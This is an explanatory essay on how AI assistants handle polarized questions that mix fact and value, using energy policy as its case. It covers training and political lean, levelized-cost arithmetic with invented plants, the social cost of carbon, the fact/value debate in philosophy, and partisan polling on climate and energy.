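# How AI assistants should answer polarized questions that mix fact and value: the case of energy policy

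## What a polarized mixed question is, and how an assistant comes to answer it

People ask AI assistants questions like "Should my country build new nuclear plants or more wind and solar?" These assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer in ordinary language. A useful answer has to address several different kinds of issue, even though the question looks like a single one.

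Some parts of the question are facts anyone can look up, such as how long the most recent reactors took to build, how far they ran over budget, and how many people have died in accidents at each kind of plant. Other parts are forecasts, such as what batteries will cost in fifteen years, or whether a country that has built no reactor for a generation can still build one on time. There is evidence for and against these forecasts, but nobody can check them yet. The rest depends on what a person cares about. Some voters fear a very rare, very large accident more than a steady toll of small harms, and others feel the reverse. People may also care about an unspoilt ridge line, this winter's bills, or waste that later generations will have to guard, and no measurement can determine how much weight each deserves. The wording of the question also contains assumptions. "Or" suggests that a country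 must choose, when it could build both, and "my country" leaves open whether the place is windy, sunny or neither.

A question is mixed if its answer depends on at least one checkable fact and at least one value judgement. As a rough test, a question has a value part if two people who agree on every relevant fact could still reasonably give different answers, and a factual part if new evidence could change the answer of people who want exactly the same things. By this test, the nuclear question has both parts, although philosophers dispute how cleanly the two can be separated.

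A question is polarized when opinion on it divides strongly along party or ideological lines. Many mixed questions are not, such as whether a town should replace its working street lamps with LEDs now or wait for them to fail. The answer depends on prices and power savings, and on how much the council values other uses of the money, such as the library, but opinion doesn't divide by party. Some polarized questions are purely factual. Americans divide by party over whether human activity has caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century, although climate scientists have established that it has.

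A question that is only mixed or only polarized is fairly easy for an assistant to answer. It can lay out the considerations about the street lamps without anyone suspecting it of partisanship. It can also state the finding on warming, since a user who dislikes that finding is disagreeing with the evidence. Neither approach works for the nuclear question, which is both polarized and mixed. A true statement about construction delays sounds to one camp like the other camp's talking point. A preference can also be mistaken for a fact. For example, "nuclear power is too expensive" combines a claim about cost with a judgment about what is worth paying.

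The public for such answers is still small but growing. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call AI their main source. Use is higher on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), so the people who bring political questions to an assistant probably hold stronger views than the public at large. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, found that 8% used AI chatbots for election information (reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Of those users, 71% were checking things they had heard elsewhere about candidates or issues, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. They were using chatbots both to check facts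 and to get advice on their vote, and a mixed question combines the two. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

### How an assistant gets its manner of answering

Developers first train a network on an enormous number of web pages, books and other documents, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The result is a base model, which only continues a text, in whatever voice the opening suggests. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B: the base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. The base model produced the voices of two opposed parties. It completed "Medicare for All would", a reference to a proposal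 for universal public health insurance, with "be a disaster for the American people". It completed a sentence about diversity programmes in the federal government by calling them "not only a good idea, they are the law".

Further training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations, then on preferences. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores.

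Suppose the raters see two answers to the nuclear question, one recommending reactors and one listing arguments on each side, and mostly prefer the list. Even if nobody has written a rule about nuclear power, the reward model will come to score lists above recommendations, and the assistant will tend to produce lists, including on questions no rater saw.

Developers have since added other training methods. Direct preference optimization, which Meta used for Llama 3.1, trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers also train current reasoning models on results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. But no program can check whether a country should build reactors, so that part of the answer still depends on preferences and written guidance.

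This training greatly changes a model's manner. After it, Llama gave balanced text on every political prompt in Tam's set, usually by remarking that the issue was complex and then listing perspectives. The sentence about Medicare for All became a plain description of a proposed reform.

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, listed defaults that included "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Express uncertainty". Users or outside developers may change a default, but neither can override a hard rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places objectivity among the firmer defaults, so a user can explicitly ask for a one-sided answer, but the assistant should not give one just because of the user's tone.

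In a document it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude, by default, to give balanced information on political questions, keep unsolicited political opinions to itself and remain factually accurate on sensitive topics. During training, Anthropic's models generate practice conversations from the constitution and rank possible answers against it, which replaces part of the work that human raters do in the classic method. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a related technique, character training, which rewards answers that better match a written list of traits. One of those traits is to answer so that nobody could tell whether the speaker is a conservative or a liberal.

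Written rules describe how a model is meant to behave, and models don't always follow them. OpenAI writes its Spec up to about three months ahead of its models' actual behavior, and it gives several reasons for the gap. For example, training cannot cover every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in a new situation.

The last influence, which comes after training, is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company running a service places before every conversation. Anthropic uses one on Claude's own website to ask for even-handedness, and reports that it makes a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to keep that instruction. A wind-industry association, for example, could in principle run an assistant that argues for wind farms, even though the model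 is balanced by default, as long as it followed Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI has promised never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover what other developers build. The same model can therefore give different answers to the nuclear question depending on where a person asks it.

### Where a political lean could enter

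A political lean is a measured tendency of a model's answers to favour one political side, and it may or may not be an error. It could enter at any of these stages. Studies commonly find that default answers tend to lean left, and *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reproduces this finding for six models. There is less agreement about where the lean comes from.

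The text an assistant is trained on may be one influence on its answers. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and used other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the text used for the first stage of training. In the material for later stages, which contained less political content overall, it was about 4.5 to one in one dataset and above six to one in another. Renewable energy was a typical topic of the left-leaning documents, while climate protection appeared in both left- and right-leaning ones.

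The researchers then compared the positions in the documents with the positions the models took on eight policy issues, including environmental protection. The average correlation was strong, at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation does not prove that different data would have produced different answers. Still, in the one model family with complete records, the base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant.

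Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about a different kind of lean. They described conflicts between two countries to seven pairs of models, each a base model and its finished version, and made the models choose which country had acted more justifiably. Most of the base models were close to neutral. In six of the seven pairs, later training moved the choices in the direction associated with the maker's country or region. The finished version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to one, while its base version showed no clear preference.

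Chance alone could produce six matches out of seven, though the sizes of the shifts make that less likely. A base model may also have a preference that a forced choice doesn't reveal. The work of Ceron and colleagues is more relevant to a question about power plants because it covers domestic policy. Bladon and Bent's result is a reason not to assume the text explains everything.

Preference training can add a political lean if the raters share a political taste, but it can also add one for reasons unrelated to taste. According to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), Fulay and colleagues found in 2024 that training for truthfulness strengthened left-leaning tendencies in larger models. If that holds widely, a lean could come from rewarding accuracy or from what the people who assembled the "truthful" examples believed was true, and these two causes call for very different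 remedies.

Written rules and system prompts reflect their writers' judgement about what counts as neutral. One trait Anthropic trains for is respect for traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats that wording as a sign that the company is adapting its model to current US political demands. Anthropic has trained on similar traits since early 2024, which weakens the charge somewhat. But it also revises them regularly, and outsiders cannot see why it added a given line.

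A balanced manner also doesn't prove that a model has lost its political lean. Tam examined the network's internal activity after training and found that the pattern separating Republican from Democratic language was still there, but the training had cut its connection to the output. Tam warns that anything that infers a user's party and amplifies it could restore the connection.

### Three ways of answering

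Neutrality means the assistant takes no side on a contested question. In the strictest form of neutrality, the assistant declines to discuss the merits at all. It might reply to the opening question, "That is for your country's voters to decide, and I don't take a position on it."

Balance means that the assistant presents the competing positions with similar depth and care. Supporters of either position should be able to recognise their case in the answer. For example, the assistant might say, "Supporters of nuclear power value its steady output and small land use, while supporters of wind and solar value how quickly they can be built and the absence of radioactive waste."

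In the calibrated-fact approach, the assistant states the facts with confidence that matches the evidence and leaves the value choice to the user. Confidence is calibrated when, for example, 80% of the claims made with 80% certainty are true. Here the assistant might reply, "Wind and solar farms almost always come online sooner than reactors. It's much less certain which mix will be cheaper for your grid by 2050. How to weigh accident risk against land use is up to you."

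The companies' own guidance draws on all three. Anthropic asks for several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, and for factual accuracy throughout. On the nuclear question, experts may agree about how long reactors take to build while the public disagrees about whether the wait is worth it. The guidance then calls for an answer that states the build time plainly and gives several perspectives on whether to accept it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test, with topics including energy independence, that marks a model down for voicing political opinions as its own, refusing to engage without good reason, or covering one side where several legitimate views exist. OpenAI adds that bias can show in emphasis and framing "even when individual facts are correct". To meet such standards, an assistant has to know whether each claim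 it makes is a statement of fact or a value judgement.

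## Where facts end and values begin in an energy question

Many claims about energy are hard to classify as only fact or only value. To arrive at a claim like "new nuclear power costs $88 per megawatt-hour," which sounds like a measurement, analysts had to forecast construction costs, choose a rate of return for investors and decide which expenses to count. Such a claim is easier to classify by separating four layers: measured facts, model-based estimates, choices of method that reflect values, and plain value choices.

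### The four layers

Measured facts describe what has already happened. The table gives emissions and death rates for the main ways of making electricity. The emissions figures are medians published in 2014 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. They cover a plant's whole life, including construction and fuel supply, and those for wind and solar are for onshore turbines and large solar farms. The death rates come from Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, and cover accidents and air pollution. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

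| Source | Greenhouse gases (grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh) | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 820 | 24.6 |
| Gas | 490 | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 24 | 1.3 |
| Wind | 11 | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 12 | 0.03 |
| Solar | 48 | 0.02 |

Even these figures rely partly on modelling. Epidemiologists infer most of coal's death toll from the statistical link between air pollution and death rates. Researchers also dispute how many people the 1986 Chernobyl accident will eventually kill. Estimates range from hundreds to about 60,000, and Our World in Data uses one near the bottom of that range. The highest estimate would raise nuclear's rate to about 0.6 deaths per TWh, far above wind and solar but still below gas. A single dam failure in China in 1975 accounts for nearly all of hydropower's deaths. An assistant can still say flatly that coal is far deadlier than nuclear, wind or solar, but it has little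 basis for ranking those three against each other.

Model-based estimates include forecasts, such as the price of gas in 2040, and calculations, such as the cost of running a grid with twice as much wind. Where evidence is lacking, modellers use their judgement. For example, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) caps wind and solar at 85% of a region's yearly generation in its national model. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026) explains that the modellers chose this limit because the model lacks the detail to estimate what reliable supply would cost above it.

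A choice of method depends on values when the calculation requires it and people with different priorities would choose differently. One such choice is what to count as a cost. In September 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed most of a 2024 rule on carbon emissions from power plants, and EPA (2026) put the savings at up to $310 billion, mainly for power companies and their customers. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimated what people breathing the extra pollution would lose, and valued the damage to health alone at more than double EPA's savings. A person could accept both numbers, since they measure different things, but they give opposite impressions of whether the repeal was worthwhile.

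Analysts also have to decide whether a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. White House guidance on cost-benefit analysis in 2023 recommended ways to weight gains and losses by who bears them, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Kenkel, an economist who commented on that guidance, sees the choice between economic efficiency and a broader measure of social welfare as an old dispute that no revision will end. The choice of research question can matter too. Kaufman (2026), in *What economists just don't get about climate change*, observes that economists tend to ask which policy cuts the next tonne of emissions most cheaply, while climate advocates want to move the whole energy system towards zero. Advocates can therefore favour an expensive policy that transforms the grid even when it fails the economists' test.

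Some energy choices are plainly about values, such as how to weigh steadier power against lower bills, the interests of people today against those of people in 2100, or the view from a village against the global climate. Economists try to measure what people prefer, for instance by comparing the prices of houses with and without a view of turbines. How much people will pay is a fact, but letting it decide the trade-off is also a value choice, because the rich can pay more for a view than the poor can, and people not yet born can't pay anything.

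### Levelized cost, with an invented example

The figure people quote most often in arguments about power plants is the levelized cost, which is the average lifetime cost of a unit of electricity from a plant, with future costs and output discounted. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which analysts reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. A cost of $1,000 due in 100 years counts as $52 today at a 3% discount rate and just over $1 at 7%.

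In its general form, with r for the discount rate and t for the year:

levelized cost = sum over all years of [costs in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t] ÷ sum over all years of [electricity in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t]

If the builder pays the whole capital cost at the start, and if output and running costs stay the same every year for n years, this reduces to:

levelized cost = (capital cost × a) ÷ yearly output + running cost per unit, where a = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

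The factor a works like a mortgage calculation, turning one large payment into equal yearly ones.

The following two plants are invented. A nuclear plant costs $7,000 per kilowatt (kW) of capacity to build and $25 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run. A gas plant costs $1,200 per kW to build and $45 per MWh to run, including fuel. Both last 40 years and run 90% of the time, producing 7.884 MWh a year for each kW. The gas plant emits 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh.

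At a 3% discount rate, a is 0.0433. The nuclear plant's capital cost is then $303 a year per kW, or $38 per MWh, and running costs bring the total to $63. The gas plant's capital cost is only $7 per MWh, and its total is $52. At 10%, a rises to 0.1023. Capital then costs $91 per MWh for nuclear and $16 for gas, bringing the totals to $116 and $61. Charging the gas plant for its carbon adds $18.50 per MWh at $50 a tonne and about $70 at $190 a tonne.

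| Discount rate | Nuclear ($/MWh) | Gas, no carbon cost | Gas, carbon at $50/tonne | Gas, carbon at $190/tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 63 | 52 | 70 | 122 |
| 10% | 116 | 61 | 79 | 131 |

For these two plants, "nuclear is cheaper than gas" is neither true nor false until someone specifies a carbon cost and a discount rate. With no carbon cost, gas is cheaper at any discount rate above about 0.4%. At $50 a tonne, nuclear is cheaper at a 3% discount rate and gas is cheaper at 10%. At $190, nuclear is cheaper at both rates. Nuclear becomes cheaper than gas at a carbon cost of about $32 a tonne if the discount rate is 3%, and about $149 if it is 10%.

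The discount rate is partly a matter of fact. A private company building a plant has to pay its lenders and shareholders the return they demand, which it can look up. A government has more freedom and may instead base the rate on how much weight later costs and benefits deserve. An analyst might use two rates in one calculation, such as 10% for the plant's financing and a much lower rate for climate damage. This is defensible because paying investors and weighing harm to future people are different tasks, but the reader needs to know that there are two rates.

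The example also makes both plants look better than they are. It ignores methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines, as well as the interest that builds up during construction, which adds to the cost of nuclear because reactors take so long to build. It also assumes that fuel costs the same for 40 years.

### What levelized cost leaves out

EIA publishes official estimates of levelized costs for new American plants each year. Its formula replaces *a* with a "fixed charge factor", which also covers taxes and interest during construction. *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) covers plants that start operating in 2031. Its averages, in 2025 dollars per MWh and after any federal tax credits, are $88 for advanced nuclear, $77 for gas, $58 for solar, $57 for onshore wind and $119 for offshore wind.

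EIA's $77 figure for gas assumes the 2024 carbon rule. In EIA's model, the rule stopped new gas plants without carbon capture from running more than 40% of the time, so their fixed costs were spread over fewer MWh. Without the rule, EIA's figure for gas was $56. EPA has since repealed that part of the rule, effective November 16, 2026, according to *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards* from GAO, Congress's audit office. An assistant that quotes $77 today should say that the figure assumes a rule that no longer applies.

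EIA itself calls direct comparisons of levelized cost across technologies misleading. Levelized cost measures the cost of a unit of electricity regardless of when it is generated. An operator can turn up a gas plant on a still winter evening, but not a wind farm, so a grid with a lot of wind power needs backup, storage or more lines to other regions. EIA's figures include a transmission charge but don't show how much capacity the rest of the grid must keep ready, though they give some idea of what it costs to fill the gaps. Solar with a four-hour battery costs $94 per MWh, against $58 for solar alone, and the battery can cover an evening but not a cloudy week. A gas turbine that runs only 10% of the time, mostly at peaks, costs $173 per MWh.

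To correct for timing, EIA estimates what a plant's output would be worth to the grid. In its illustration, a wind turbine costs $2,000 per kW to build and $40 per kW a year to maintain, and it runs at 30% of capacity. With a fixed charge factor of 9%, its levelized cost is $84 per MWh. EIA adds the turbine's revenue, mostly from selling energy and a little from helping to meet peak demand, and subtracts the cost of the extra reserves it requires. The result is $76 per MWh, so the turbine is worth less than it costs. In other regions it is worth more than it costs, and for 2031 EIA projects far more new wind than new solar, although their levelized costs are almost the same.

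Cost estimates that leave out backup and storage usually make wind and solar look cheaper than they are, while estimates that leave out carbon and air pollution make coal and gas look cheaper than they are. A partisan can therefore mislead with accurate figures by choosing which omission to mention. Utility Dive reports that the investment bank Lazard, in its 2026 analysis, found unsubsidized renewables still "the most cost-competitive form of new-build generation", though costs were rising for every technology. That finding is well supported as a statement about levelized cost, but it doesn't establish that a grid running mainly on wind and solar would be the cheapest.

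### The social cost of carbon

The $50 and $190 in the example are close to figures that US governments have used for the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual calculation. Economists project population, income and emissions, then use a climate model to estimate how much warming the extra tonne adds. They convert the effects of that warming into money and discount the damages to a present value. Discounting has a large effect on the result because carbon dioxide keeps doing harm long after it is emitted.

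*The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025) shows how different assumptions change the estimated social cost of CO2. On a path to 2 °C of warming, the estimate was $93 a tonne with a high discount rate and $1,200 with a low one. Swapping one published damage function (a formula that links warming to economic loss) for another changed the estimate about threefold. At the medium discount rate, it rose from $400 on a 1.5 °C path to $710 on a 3 °C path.

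Economists often build the discount rate from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = ρ + η × g

Here g is the expected growth in consumption per person, which is a forecast, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, reduces the weight given to future welfare simply because it comes later, so it is close to a pure value judgement about how much later people count. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern saw no ethical reason to count later people for less, so he set ρ at 0.1%, enough to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% because he thought the overall discount rate should match the returns people demand on investments. Critics of Stern replied that his assumptions would have people today saving far more than they do.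 The trouble with Nordhaus's method is that market returns reflect only the choices of people now alive. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2025), a statistical analysis of published estimates, finds that raising ρ by one percentage point lowers the estimated social cost of carbon by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

Federal agencies began to use the social cost of carbon regularly after a court ruling in 2008. The Department of Transportation had left it out of a fuel economy rule, and the judges wrote that the value of reducing emissions "is certainly not zero". EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) quotes the ruling and describes what followed. In 2010 a working group of agencies under President Obama published the first common set of estimates. The group counted damage worldwide and used discount rates of 2.5%, 3%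 and 5%.

The 2013 revision was a change in evidence, since the group adopted newer versions of its three models and kept the same discount rates. Two figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) show the size of the effect. For emissions in 2030 at a 2.5% discount rate, the 2010 estimate was $50 in 2007 dollars, and the estimate that President Biden restored in 2021 was $89 in 2020 dollars. Inflation explains about $11 of the $39 difference, and the newer models explain nearly all the rest.

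The first Trump administration used the same models but made different choices. From 2017 its agencies counted only damage within the United States and discounted future damage at 3% and 7%, which produced an estimate of between $1 and $8 a tonne in a 2019 rule on power plants. Biden reversed those choices when he restored the earlier figures, again without new evidence.

The dispute over whose damage to count also mixes fact and value. Supporters of counting worldwide damage argue that harm abroad affects Americans, and that other countries will cut their emissions if the United States cuts its own. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate, and think a federal analysis should put Americans first. Whether other countries would reciprocate is a hard factual question, but deciding how much a flood in Bangladesh should weigh in an American rule requires a value judgment.

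In 2023 EPA changed both the evidence and the choices behind its estimate of the social cost of carbon. Its new central estimate was $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, at a discount rate of 2%. The estimate was $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. Rennert and colleagues, whose model supplied one of EPA's three damage estimates, got $185 and broke down the increase from an older model's $44. New climate modelling and projections of population, income and emissions, together with a 3% discount rate, raised the figure to $59. New research on damages raised it to $80. Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 2% added the remaining $105, or 74% of the total increase.

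That percentage makes the discount rate look more dominant than it was, because the lower rate multiplied damages that the other updates had already enlarged. The updates to science and damages multiplied the estimate by 1.8, and the lower rate multiplied it by 2.3. Rennert and colleagues chose 2% partly on evidence that real interest rates had fallen over recent decades, but letting interest rates guide how much weight to give future harm was a value judgement. The damage estimates also depend on value judgements. Deaths from heat and cold make up $90 of the $185, and economists usually price a death by what people pay to reduce their own risks, which gives a lower price in poorer countries.

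The second Trump administration has dropped the official figure. A January 2025 executive order disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. A later order revoked the 2023 guidance, which used a 2% rate, and restored the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. In a May 2025 White House memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions, even where the courts require them to count the emissions, and to consider only domestic effects unless a wider analysis is required.

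Clark gave uncertainty as his reason, arguing that comparing very uncertain dollar figures with more concrete costs misleads the public. He listed eight sources of doubt, but they are of different kinds. Scientists have settled the question of whether human emissions are changing the climate. Future population and economic growth really are uncertain. The discount rate is also on the list, and research can never settle it completely. EPA's 2023 report, on the other side of the dispute, had also blurred the line between fact and value by presenting its three discount rates as a way of handling uncertainty about market interest rates.

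Leaving the money value blank makes the cost count as zero in the final sum. Friedman, a journalist who covered the memo, quoted the economist Michael Greenstone's complaint that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. The complaint is fair about the damage estimates, but the old figure never rested on facts alone. Some who favour climate policy were less sorry to lose the figure. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* argues that the loss may even help future American climate policy.

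As of December 2026, the federal government has no official social cost of carbon. The concept still appears in state policy. Pope (2026) reported in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that the Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to it. Research also continues. In a November 2026 working paper, *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner accounted for differences in warming between seasons, which raised projected damage to mid-century growth by about 16%. An assistant asked for "the" social cost of carbon can give $190 as EPA's 2023 central estimate, state the discount rate behind it, and add that the government has since withdrawn the estimate.

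### Whether anyone can separate the layers

Some philosophers doubt that even the factual layers can be free of values. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
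4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to make a mistake.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. Anyone would demand more evidence that the drug was safe. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Energy analysts face it when they decide whether the evidence shows that a country can build a reactor in seven years. If they wrongly say yes, the country may run short of power, and if they wrongly say no, it may burn gas for an extra decade. An analyst who is more worried about shortages will demand more evidence before saying yes than one who is more worried about emissions, even if they read the same studies.

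Richard Jeffrey disputed the first premise in 1956. He argued that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability, say 60% for the seven-year reactor, and leave the decision to whoever must live with the result. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that scientists must still accept the hypothesis that the probability is 60%. His answer has some force, but a mistake of a few points in a probability usually matters less than a mistaken yes or no, so reporting probabilities reduces the influence of values even if it can't remove it.

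Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and widened it, showing that inductive risk arises throughout a study, not just at its conclusion. In one of her examples, experts examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. A scientist has to settle such borderline cases before there is any probability to report. Energy analysts make a similar judgment when they decide whether to include an unusually late reactor in the average.

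Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. They may help decide how much evidence is enough, because mistakes have consequences, but they must not serve as reasons to believe a claim or to ignore evidence against it. For example, an analyst who fears shortages may ask for more proof that reactors will be finished on time, but must not leave out past delays because nuclear power seems good for the climate.

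Hilary Putnam's challenge, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), concerns language. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Words such as "cruel" describe and evaluate at the same time.
2. Nobody can split such a word into a neutral description plus an attitude, because a person who missed the evaluative point wouldn't know which new cases it covers.
3. So a statement such as "he was a cruel king" can be true or false and also be an evaluation.
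4. So it is a mistake to suppose that every statement is either a fact or a value judgement.

Energy debates are full of such words, including "clean", "reliable", "safe", "waste" and "unspoilt", as in "an unspoilt ridge". Other philosophers, notably R. M. Hare, rejected the second premise and held that careful speakers can always separate the description from the approval. On practical questions they often can. A speaker can replace "wind power is clean" with "wind power emits about 11 grams per kilowatt-hour over its life" and let the listener decide whether to approve. "Reliable" is harder, because the speaker must first decide whether it means a plant that rarely breaks down, a standard solar panels do well on, or one that can run on demand.

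Putnam rejected a dichotomy between facts and values, the idea that every statement is purely one or the other, but he accepted distinguishing them where it helps. A modest reply to both arguments is therefore that people can still label the layers of a question as mainly fact or mainly value, even if no layer is purely either. Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch made a proposal of this kind in 2015. They accept that facts and values are entangled in policy research, and suggest that researchers act like mapmakers, showing where each policy path leads and which value assumptions lie behind it.

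One way to apply the label is to make a conditional statement. For the invented plants, an assistant could say, "At a 3% discount rate, nuclear is cheaper once carbon costs more than about $32 a tonne. At 10%, the threshold is about $149." A person who wants strong climate policy and a person who opposes it can both accept that without agreeing on the right rate, because the value choices are stated as conditions and the rest is arithmetic.

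A conditional answer still involves some judgement, because its writer has to choose which assumptions to vary, and varying all of them would make the answer unreadable. For a real plant, the $7,000 construction cost would be an estimate and would carry inductive risk, since an analyst has to decide how much weight to give the worst overruns. An assistant can say which projects the estimate is based on and how much the answer would change if the next reactor cost $10,000. For the invented plants at 3%, the threshold would rise from $32 a tonne to about $76.

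## How the public divides on climate and energy

A voter may oppose a carbon tax because she doubts that carbon dioxide is warming the planet, because she accepts the warming but thinks the tax would cost more than it is worth, or because she distrusts any plan from the other party. A pollster who asks only about the tax would record the same "no" in each case. Her reason matters to anyone answering her questions, because evidence can address a doubt about warming but does less to settle what is worth paying and may do nothing about distrust of a party.

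Political scientists call dislike of the other side affective polarization, and it can grow even when views on policy don't change. In a 2022 Pew survey, 72% of Republicans said Democrats were more immoral than other Americans, up from 47% in 2016, and 63% of Democrats said the same of Republicans, up from 35%.

Party loyalty can also affect how people answer factual questions. John Bullock and colleagues, in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), offered some survey respondents a small payment for each correct answer to questions on which the parties usually differ. The payments shrank the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. Without payment, some people apparently gave the answer that favored their party even though they knew the right answer, or knew that they didn't know it. Party gaps in climate surveys may therefore overstate the difference in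 sincere beliefs, though nobody knows by how much.

### What divides Americans and what doesn't

Democrats and Republicans disagree about the cause of global warming about as much as they do about any energy policy, even though the cause is a factual question that scientists have answered. In March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports 90% and 28% for the same month.

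Wording explains part of the difference. Pew let people say that there was no solid evidence of warming or that they weren't sure, and 29% of adults chose one of those answers. Gallup took the warming for granted and asked whether human pollution or natural change had done more to cause it. NCSE's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* (2026) quotes the question in full. Gallup also counted independents separately, while Pew grouped people who lean towards a party with that party's members, so Gallup's partisans were probably more committed.

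The gap was much smaller in 2001, when 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of global warming. Since then the evidence has grown stronger, and the parties have moved in opposite directions.

Views also vary within parties. About four in ten Republicans under 30 attribute warming mostly to human activity, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. Many Republicans who reject the human cause still accept that the planet has warmed. In a telephone survey of 700 adults for Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment* (2025), 52% of Republicans and 94% of Democrats said there was solid evidence that the planet had warmed over the past four decades.

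The gap between the parties depends heavily on the energy source. In *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), Gallup asked whether the country should put more, less or the same emphasis on producing energy from each of six sources. The table shows the share of each party, including people who lean towards it, who wanted more emphasis.

| Energy source | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
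|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 81 | 22 | 59 |
| Solar | 87 | 38 | 49 |
| Oil | 17 | 54 | 37 |
| Natural gas | 28 | 59 | 31 |
| Coal | 9 | 39 | 30 |
| Nuclear | 42 | 52 | 10 |

Nuclear power divides the parties least, but the gap varies widely with the question pollsters ask. EPIC's *About half of Americans view climate and energy policy as very important*, from an energy institute at the University of Chicago, found a gap of only 5 points on incentives for nuclear energy, which fewer than half of Americans supported. Pew Research Center found a 17-point gap on expanding nuclear power, with 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats in favour. Gallup's 2025 poll, as The Post Millennial reported, found a 28-point gap on support for nuclear energy, with 74% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats in favour.

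Sex divides people more than party does on whether to have a nuclear plant nearby. Gallup found that 67% of women and 38% of men opposed one in their area, a gap of 29 points, compared with 19 points between the parties. Views also overlap across party lines. In a November 2025 survey for Yale and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), liberal Democrats were slightly more willing to have a nuclear plant nearby (37%) than liberal and moderate Republicans were (32%).

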